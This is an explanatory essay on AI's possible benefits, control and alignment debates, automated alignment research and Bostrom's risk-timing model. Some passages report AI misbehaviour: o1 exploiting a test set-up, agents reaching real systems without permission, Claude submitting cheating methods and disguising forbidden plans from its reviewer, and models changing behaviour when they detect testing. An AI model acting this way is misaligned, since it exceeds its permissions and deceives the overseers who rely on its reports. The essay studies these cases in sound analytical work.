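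On the day Anthropic released Amodei's video, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They describe forecasts of a compressed century as technological determinism, the belief that technology will overcome every obstacle. That description fits the investor video better than Amodei's 2024 essay, which includes human constraints among five factors that limit what intelligence can do.

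### More code, but few more releases

Software is a useful test of this argument because companies can release programs without clinical trials. In a study that the business school MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The drug example suggests one explanation. A 180% rise makes coding 2.8 times as fast. If coding had taken about 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else sped up, releases would rise by 30%. That is only a rough fit, since 180% is the top of the range. Alternatively, programmers may be writing more code for each release, or more code of little value.

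Narayanan expects something similar in science. In a September 2026 post, he wrote that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He thinks a similar result should be the default expectation as AI takes over research tasks, though he says it isn't guaranteed. He also worries that scientists who all use the same few models will have increasingly similar ideas. Individual researchers could then publish more while science as a whole moved no faster.

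The gap between activity and results could be wider in medicine than in software, because medicine has much longer delays after the creative work is done. But downloads are a poor guide to the value of a cure, since patients with pancreatic cancer would not ignore an effective drug as people might ignore another note-taking app. The software study is most relevant to sciences in which people must test, approve and adopt what AI produces, and least relevant to mathematics.

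### Climate change and poverty

Javorsky's first question is easier to answer for climate change, because people already know many ways to cut emissions. They can build wind and solar farms, insulate houses and put a price on carbon. In 2023 the International Energy Agency estimated that technologies not yet on the market would provide about 35% of the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050, so roughly two-thirds could come from things people can already buy. A coordination problem makes governments slow to use them, because the costs fall on particular voters and industries now, while the benefits are spread across the world and over decades.

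Invention can still make such a problem easier to solve. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% during the 2010s and early 2020s, and many countries now build solar farms because they are cheap, whatever their neighbours do. If AI found equally cheap ways to store electricity or make steel without coal, governments would have less to negotiate about. They would still need to approve power lines and replace factories that have decades of use left.

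A more immediate worry is that people will delay action while they wait for AI. *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025) describes supporters of superintelligence who argue that society isn't organised to solve climate change, so it should bet on AI instead. Donovan objects that this takes money and talent away from clean energy and climate measurement. He overstates his case by claiming that a superintelligence would need perfect knowledge of the world, since people solve plenty of problems without such knowledge. But carbon dioxide builds up while people wait, and a society that can't agree to use solar panels might not agree to follow an AI's recommendations.

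Poverty includes even plainer examples. Doctors have known since the late 1960s that a cheap mixture of sugar, salts and water prevents most deaths from diarrhoea, yet UNICEF estimates that fewer than half of the young children who need it receive it. Money is not scarce on a world scale either. The World Bank counts about 800 million people living on less than $3 a day. If each were $1 a day short of that line, closing the gap would cost about $290 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of world output. That leaves out the cost of finding people and getting the money to them, which would be hardest in war zones.

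Most of the fall in extreme poverty since 1990 came from economic growth, above all in China and India, and much less from aid from rich countries. An AI that helped poor economies grow might therefore do more than one that invented another cheap medicine. But a growing share of the poorest people live in countries with armed conflict or very weak governments, where good economic advice is of little use until someone can act on it.

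## Can people get the benefits and keep control?

AI systems that planned experiments, ran trials and built factories on their own might remove much of the delay between an idea and its benefits. But critics of the strong promise argue that systems that can act without people, in ways people cannot check, are also the hardest to control. The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* counts the alignment problem as solved only if people can also get a significant share of the benefits superintelligent systems could provide, so locking those systems away would not be enough.

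### Why hard problems may need persistent machines

The best-known version of the critics' argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They claim that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*).

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to the book, compares three medical problems. It suggests that Alzheimer's might yield to some fairly simple drug discoveries, while cancer seems more likely to need an AI that understands large parts of biology far better than any scientist does. It presents both judgements as uncertain. It predicts that ageing will need a system that is "dogged, strategic, and goal-oriented enough" to work out biochemistry in great depth.

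Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the persistence that such work requires. Companies will keep training AI on harder problems, and a system that finds ways around obstacles will score better than one that stops at them. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they write that this tends to make AIs "want" things. They mean only that a system, whether or not it has feelings, reliably steers towards certain outcomes and adapts when something gets in the way, as a chess program does when it plays to win.

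Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 2024 hacking exercise in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that turned out not to be running. The model found a weakness in the test set-up, started the program itself and made it print the answer. They point out that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack.

They also argue that training may not produce the goal its designers had in mind. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, but it gave them separate desires for things like hot meals and popular friends. For a long time those desires helped people leave descendants, but birth control now lets people pursue them without having children. An AI might likewise pursue something that went along with high scores in training, then behave differently once it had more options. Anyone who tried to correct it would be an obstacle to that pursuit.

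This argument is most convincing for problems like ageing, which need years of varied work and where nobody can quickly check a proposed answer. It is less convincing for mathematics, where Lean lets people accept a proof without trusting the system that found it. A system can also persist at one task without forming a goal that outlasts it. But Lean checks only the proof, so people would need another way to find out what the system did while looking for it.

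Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, has a similar worry about how companies train AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward answers that people rate highly, which can teach a model to influence the raters. Dihal noticed a related tension in fiction, where machines humanlike enough to fulfil people's hopes are also able to refuse. Bengio thinks developers can avoid this problem by building very capable systems that have no goals.

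### The danger of an obedient machine

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written widely on quantum computing and AI, argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that the most important issue is how much power a superintelligence gives to whoever directs it. He thinks control is the wrong thing to concentrate on, because a dictator or a doomsday cult could use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to do enormous damage. His example of such a cult is Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

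Nielsen's main reason is that the same knowledge is often both useful and harmful. Quantum mechanics helped scientists develop modern materials and medicines, and it also helped them build nuclear weapons. He doesn't think they could have had the materials and medicines without the weapons.

Nielsen calls the worst case a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that a small group with ordinary training could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one, but admits that this belief rests partly on intuition. At present, the need for rare skills gives some protection. Aum Shinrikyo had money and members with scientific training, but its attacks killed far fewer people than it intended. A very capable AI could speed up the discovery of dangerous methods and supply the missing expertise.

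AI companies can train their systems to refuse such requests. In a later talk, Nielsen doubts this will work for long, because armies and open-source developers may set different limits, and because safeguards are easy to remove from a model that anyone can download. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made one open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen concludes that alignment research may add to the danger by making powerful AI easier to sell.

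That conclusion seems too strong. A reader who replied to the talk suggested aligning AI systems to a rule against developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. An AI that followed this rule would be safer than one that did whatever its owner asked. But the rule would protect everyone only if all the most powerful systems followed it. Persuading every developer to adopt it is a coordination problem that alignment research will not solve.

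### Is the danger too speculative?

Many AI researchers reject the whole discussion. Nielsen quotes Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, who called talk of existential risk "premature" and said superintelligence "will be under our control". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and analogies instead of the evidence their title leads readers to expect.

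Nobody has observed a superintelligence, let alone lost control of one. Nielsen replies that nobody can fully satisfy demands for a detailed scenario, because any route to catastrophe that people can describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. This explains why the evidence is thin but doesn't supply what is missing. It supports uncertainty much better than it supports the confident "everyone dies" of the book's title. Predictions that a superintelligence would stay under control, or would cure ageing, also rest on thin evidence.

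A more practical reply is that people would have help against these threats. Nielsen considers this the best objection to his view. Governments can restrict the equipment for making viruses, companies can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and AI can help with both. People have usually dealt with the problems of new technologies as they appeared, including the hole in the ozone layer. Nielsen expects this approach to work well in the short term, but he thinks it could fail if dangerous abilities arrive faster than institutions can adapt. He also sees no guarantee that defence will be as easy as attack.

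Delays in medicine make this harder for defenders. An AI might design a vaccine within a day of a new outbreak, but doctors would still have to test it and factories make billions of doses. An attacker also has to do slow physical work, but doesn't have to run a safety trial. Faster detection, better masks and cleaner indoor air would help because people can have them in place before anyone knows which virus is coming.

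Relying on AI for defence could also give it more power over people. In a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a superintelligence secretly releases a virus that causes many rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that the two don't present the story as a forecast.

### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 made one part of the argument less speculative. AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking skills reached real outside computer systems without permission. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within testers' limits in internal tests.

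These events fit the claim that systems good at overcoming obstacles will sometimes overcome those that people set on purpose. They also show that a developer can misjudge how well it has sealed off a test. They are much weaker evidence that the systems have lasting goals. An agent that breaks into a computer to do better on a test may have no aim beyond the test, and a badly designed exercise may leave it unclear which computers are off limits.

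The events' implications for more capable systems are also unclear. Better models might understand their limits more accurately or find more ways around them. The companies found out what had happened, and OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, so people still had some control. But that decision depended on tests that revealed the model's faults. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can already tell when people are testing them and change their behaviour. A more capable model that did this well could pass the same tests and be released.

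### Can alignment keep up?

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers may get only one chance to align a superintelligence. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful because AI has improved through many small steps. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Each new model lets researchers find faults in their methods while mistakes are still survivable.

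This approach requires the steps to stay small and alignment research to advance as fast as AI. AI might help with the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If so, a shortage of expert time is part of what slows alignment research, and that is one of the obstacles AI seems best able to remove.

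Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the idea on ten common faults of language models. The faults included deception, privacy violations and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. (The team's first release had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

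For each fault, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. It then received the model's scores on three to five public tests, shared them with the other copies and tried again. The copies never saw the test questions. The rules barred them from making the small model imitate a stronger one, so any improvement had to come from the method.

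The team measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. A model that rises from 40% to 85% gains 45 of the 60 missing points, which closes 75% of the gap. The team combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one of them. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

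According to a summary by Anthropic, Claude's best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also raised scores on a test that Claude had not been targeting, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every fault.

The team also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and Claude beat the best idea for each, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. But Claude's best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. Claude also had roughly 150 attempts and saw its score after each, whereas the researchers had one attempt and no feedback. Chen and colleagues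 say the comparison isn't direct, and suggest that people could refine the methods Claude finds.

Another experiment came closer to what a company might want to do. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was trying to improve the score on the same audit that the team then used to compare the two versions of Opus. Sonnet also scores 156 on the team's capability index and Opus only 158, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could align a far more capable successor.

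### Trusting the researcher

The obvious objection to this plan is that it relies on systems that may not be trustworthy. Good's 1965 condition that the machine must tell people how to control it raised the same problem. Yudkowsky has long argued that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with the job.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods that Claude proposed (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, Claude had resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 was among the results that the team reported. The reviewer and the model that later confirmed the cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Claude's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but it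 warns that this may not be true of later models.

People can sometimes use a worker they don't trust, as long as they can check the work. Chen and colleagues kept the test data where Claude could not reach it, and anyone can rerun the resulting models. The objection is therefore weaker than it first seems for these ten faults, but much stronger for faults that nobody yet knows how to measure, which Chen and colleagues exclude from their claim.

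Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the plan could go badly wrong even if no AI deliberately sabotages it. People eventually have to decide whether a new system is safe enough to release, which takes judgements that nobody can check directly. Researchers cannot put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something vital to see what it does, so they have to infer its behaviour from safer tests. An AI trained to produce research that people approve of will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

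They also discuss how to combine evidence. Suppose five safety tests each miss a dangerous system one time in five. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times (0.2<sup>5</sup>). But if all five rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and are useless when it is, the chance of missing the danger is at least 10%. Copies of one AI are likely to share assumptions, so a thousand reassuring studies by Claude could be much weaker evidence than they seem.

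*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that developers might avoid the worst of this by first building AI systems comparable to the most competent and trustworthy people, then asking those systems to solve the rest of alignment. For this to work, AI has to become good enough to do the research before it becomes too capable for people to check. Chen and colleagues' results make it look likely that AI will become good enough at research on faults with good tests. Whether people could check the harder research in time is still unknown.

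### Getting the benefits from tools

Several researchers would avoid the problem by not building general, independent agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a large collection of AI services. One service might design molecules, another might predict side effects, and others would develop new services. Together they could eventually do almost anything a superintelligence could, without any one system having goals of its own.

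Splitting up the work among AI systems may not be enough to keep people in control if those systems are themselves agents. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Drexler's services would have narrower jobs than those agents, so the finding raises a concern about his proposal but doesn't refute it.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues for tool AI in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and capability in one system. Systems with only one or two of these properties can still be extremely useful. He would require developers of more autonomous systems to state and justify the probability of a serious failure, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries.

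Aguirre believes that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. He accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He thinks people can wait, because they can still build more powerful AI once they know how to do it safely. Humanity as a whole can wait, but many people who are ill now would die before the cures arrived.

Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, is the most technical of the three. He and his colleagues introduced it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a system that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. The 2026 version would work roughly as follows:

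1. Software rewrites the training text to separate claims from facts. If someone writes online that a herb cures cancer, the system records only that a person said so.
2. Developers train a predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given all this evidence. They never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers.
3. Before another AI system acts, the predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause serious harm. If the estimate is too high, ordinary software blocks the action.

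Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare and that nothing in the training favours them. They have not yet specified the software for the first step, and their proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. Someone could still build an agent around the predictor, for instance by repeatedly asking it which action would most likely achieve a goal and then taking that action.

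### Which benefits could tools deliver?

AlphaFold shows how much a tool can do when people know exactly what they want to predict. Better tools of this kind could probably improve drug design, weather forecasts and the search for new materials. Some of the harshest critics of AI think the list could be longer. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes how a very careful international project might use a weak AI to extract medical facts from research papers, then train another system on those facts alone, so that it learned nothing about programming or human psychology. MIRI thinks such a project might find cures for cancer and many diseases of ageing before the first warning sign appeared.

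MIRI still advises against trying, because it trusts very few people to stop at that warning sign. It also thinks a system that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually have to reason more generally, because medical facts depend on the wider world.

Tool AI is less likely to bring Amodei's compressed century, which depends on systems that run the whole research process. Suppose choosing questions and checking results takes a fifth of a research project's time, and people keep doing that part at their present speed. Even if tools did everything else instantly, the project would go only five times as fast, half the speed-up Amodei expects. Fields where software can check results, such as mathematics, could go faster.

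Tools also cannot do what Alexander wants from a Gardener, because a system that people direct cannot overrule them. Tools might help rivals check that both sides are keeping an agreement, but the rivals would still have to want one. Tools do little to address Nielsen's concern, since a program that designs medicines under human direction will also design a poison for someone who wants one. Aguirre accepts this and would restrict what developers can release to the public.

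### Would competition allow it?

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two strong reasons for companies to turn tools into agents. An agent can act on its conclusions without waiting for a person, and it can learn faster because it chooses its own data and experiments. A drug company whose AI plans and runs the next experiment overnight will get ahead of a rival whose AI waits for a scientist to arrive in the morning, so keeping to tools is another coordination problem.

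Aguirre therefore wants legal limits on the computing power that developers use for the largest systems, rather than relying on companies to choose tools voluntarily. He also argues that the race between the United States and China makes no sense, because a superintelligence would take power from whichever government built it. A government that expected to keep control would still want to build one first, so the political dispute over racing depends largely on the technical dispute over whether a superintelligence can be controlled.

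The limits would also be harder to introduce now than when Aguirre proposed them. By autumn 2026 many businesses had begun to use agents for ordinary work, so governments would have to restrict products that people already pay for.

Scientist AI faces a similar difficulty. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that approaches designed to be safe from the start usually differ greatly from the standard method of training the best models. A company that switched to one might fall behind. But Bengio's predictor could also check the safety of other companies' agents, and those companies might buy it if it prevented expensive accidents. It would have to understand an agent's plans well enough to predict the harm, so it would need to improve about as fast as the agents did.

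## Could the benefits justify accepting a risk of catastrophe?

If people wait for safer AI, some who are ill now will die before the cures arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how large a risk of disaster would be worth taking, for the people alive today, to get the cures sooner. The result shocked some readers because Bostrom had long been one of the best-known advocates of caution.

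### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill her at once, but without it the disease will kill her before long. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some critics use for building superintelligence and which suggests that humanity would be safe if it refused to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone alive now will die within decades unless medicine changes a great deal.

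Bostrom adopts a *person-affecting view*, which judges an act morally by its effects on particular people, here those alive now, not by how many people come to exist. He leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether people live in a computer simulation and whether digital minds have moral status.

The surgery analogy is weak in one respect. A heart patient risks only her own life, usually with her consent, whereas launching a superintelligence would risk the lives of everyone, including healthy children and people who had refused to accept the risk.

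### The simplest calculation

Suppose people must launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they have L<sub>0</sub> years left to live on average. If they launch it, everyone dies at once with probability p, and otherwise the average rises to L<sub>1</sub> years. Launching raises expected remaining life when

(1 − p) × L<sub>1</sub> > L<sub>0</sub>, which means p < 1 − L<sub>0</sub>/L<sub>1</sub>.

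Bostrom sets L<sub>0</sub> at 40 years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. For L<sub>1</sub>, he assumes that new medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. It rises if life after the launch is also better.

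| Remaining life after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking | The same, if life is also twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| 120 years | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 80 years | 50% | 75% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The first and last rows are Bostrom's, and the other two apply his formula. The 120-year row roughly matches Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan. The 80-year row doubles the years people have left, and the 60-year row is Bostrom's example of a launch that might leave ageing untreated. The 97% limit depends on stopping ageing almost completely, and there is little evidence yet that anyone can do this.

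When a reader described the paper's 97% figure online as an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that it is only the level of risk above which launching stops raising life expectancy under the model's assumptions, and that the model ignores many important factors.

### How long to wait for safer AI

In practice, people could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's next model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage a year.

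If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it drops to 45% in the first year, and the chance of a successful launch rises from 50% to 55%. That gain is well worth waiting for, even though 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die in the meantime. Later years bring smaller gains. After 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19%, and the loss from waiting any longer would outweigh the gain.

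In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r),

where m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. In the example this is (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105), or about 19%. If research halved the risk every year, p* would be only 3.4%, but people starting from 50% would get there in 3.9 years. Very slow research also favours an early launch in most cases, since waiting then achieves little. (One entry in the table of waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is wrong. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

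Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table shows the best waiting times when safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year.

| What the model includes | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Also discounts the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also makes life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
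| Also gives extra years diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting has a larger effect than these figures show. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. If safety research made no progress, discounting would lower the highest risk worth taking from 97% to about 44%.

Allowing for the diminishing value of extra years has a smaller effect. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which is the bet in the 80-year row above. But by the figure he takes from health economics, doubling the remaining life still makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so the limit for that bet falls only from 50% to 40%. Someone who refuses the bet even at a 10% risk of death must value extra years much less than this figure implies, or care about something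 besides how long they live.

The model's assumed death rate of 2.5% a year also favours launching sooner. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.76% of the world's population a year, less than a third of that rate. At 0.76%, the formula gives a launch threshold of about 6% instead of 19%, although the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, while the model keeps it constant.

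### Why hurry first and pause later

Bostrom's fuller model separates the years before anyone can build AGI from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its help.

In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% over the next year, then by 5% a year for five years. A starting risk of 50% drops to about 35% after the first four months and to 26% a year later. Another year would lower it only to about 25%, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

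Suppose that AGI would normally take ten years to arrive, with the risk falling by 5% a year until then, but that people could build it sooner by hurrying. For the same starting risk, the best choice in the model is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26%. Taking the full ten years and then pausing would reduce it to about 16%, but at the model's death rate more than a fifth of the people alive today would die in those ten years. Hurrying therefore means accepting a larger chance of killing everyone in return for fewer ordinary deaths.

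He also considers tests that help show how dangerous a system is. In one scenario, they raise the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails.

Better medicine without superintelligence would weaken the case for speed. If death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI existed, the 1.3-year pause would lengthen to 6.3 years, or almost 15 with a 1.5% discount rate. Tool AI might help develop such medicine, but Bostrom doubts that the treatments would arrive quickly, because they need long trials and then have to reach most of the world.

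### The old, the sick and the poor

People of different ages would choose different launch dates. Suppose a successful launch left everyone with 80 years to live. In expected years of life, an 80-year-old who otherwise had nine years left would gain from a launch if the risk of catastrophe were below about 89%, but a 20-year-old who otherwise had 60 years left would gain only if it were below 25%.

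Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people have less to lose from a launch and more to gain, and that the old and sick can't wait for better odds. A policy that gives priority to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier date. For poor people, this depends on the treatments reaching them.

One argument for waiting is that the young should have priority, because a person who has lived for seventy years has already had a full life. Bostrom thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people today are often ill or lonely, and a successful launch could change that. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

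### Counting future generations

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom had reached almost the opposite conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. If humanity spreads through space, an enormous number of people could have good lives. Each year of delay reduces that number, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible good, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, if humanity could flourish for a billion years, a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by more than one in 100 million would be worthwhile.

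The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about whose interests count. Most people probably hold a view in between, and even a little concern for future generations changes the result a lot. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model to see what would happen if people alive today gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

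### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström's first objection is that Bostrom's paper neglects future people. He accuses Bostrom of giving himself an excuse. If anyone objects to a reckless recommendation, Bostrom can say he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is also responsible for choosing which view to study first, and he dreads policymakers taking the paper literally.

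Bostrom told readers online that the person-affecting view is not his complete ethics. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can learn something by examining one part at a time. The paper states its moral assumption in the abstract and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But it presents some conclusions without mentioning that assumption, such as the claim that surgery is the right analogy. Bostrom accepted that people may well quote the paper carelessly.

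Häggström also objects that people care about more than their own years of life. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and the evidence on how people regard extinction is mixed. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most participants did not at first judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed 80% of humanity, but many more did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

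Bostrom partly answers this. He says old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, so these preferences roughly cancel out. He concedes that people also want the world not to end, and says this belongs in a separate analysis. But many people alive today have that wish, so his calculation leaves out something that matters to the people it is about.

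Another critic pointed out that the model treats a 20% chance of killing everyone as equal to killing a randomly chosen 20% of people for certain, provided the survivors get the same long lives. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, even though humanity would survive it. Bostrom replied that killing people on purpose may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same, and that the second plan would leave people with very unequal lives. Both distinctions are reasonable, but they depend on moral considerations that a count of life-years leaves out.

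Finally, Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He would not require everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that an analysis of the odds can inform a decision, whoever makes it, as it would for a heart patient considering an operation. That is true, but the patient can refuse the operation, and most of the world's population currently has no way to refuse superintelligence.

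### "An extra year or two"

Häggström worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to go faster. By September 2026, Amodei was instead arguing, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his position hardened because companies were increasingly using AI to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

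Amodei proposed slowing AI development rather than halting training. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments to seek wider international coordination. He also insisted that slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He believed companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained "even an extra year or two" and used it to advance alignment.

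Bostrom's simpler model gives a rough idea of how much a delay would have to reduce the risk. If launching now carries a 10% risk, a two-year delay would raise life expectancy if it cut the risk to below about 5.5% at the model's death rate, or below about 8.8% at the world's actual death rate. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a delay is worthwhile by this measure even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

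Amodei and Bostrom differ more about when to slow down. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress after AGI exists, so he would do most of the waiting then. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, which is a reason to do some of the waiting now. They disagree partly about how much researchers can learn from today's systems that will still apply to far more capable ones.

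Bostrom also lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

- development could move to secret projects or less careful countries;
- researchers could keep improving chips and algorithms, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends;
- governments could exempt military work, or build an oppressive system to enforce the rules;
- a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban.

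He is most favourable to a pause by a single company with a lead. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends automatically when a rival catches up.

Altman agreed that companies need to pace the development of frontier AI and promised to let similar evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that their companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems.

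### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei published a second part and announced that Anthropic was taking a small step of this kind alone. It had postponed the pretraining of its next major model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to make the model better aligned and harder to steal, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

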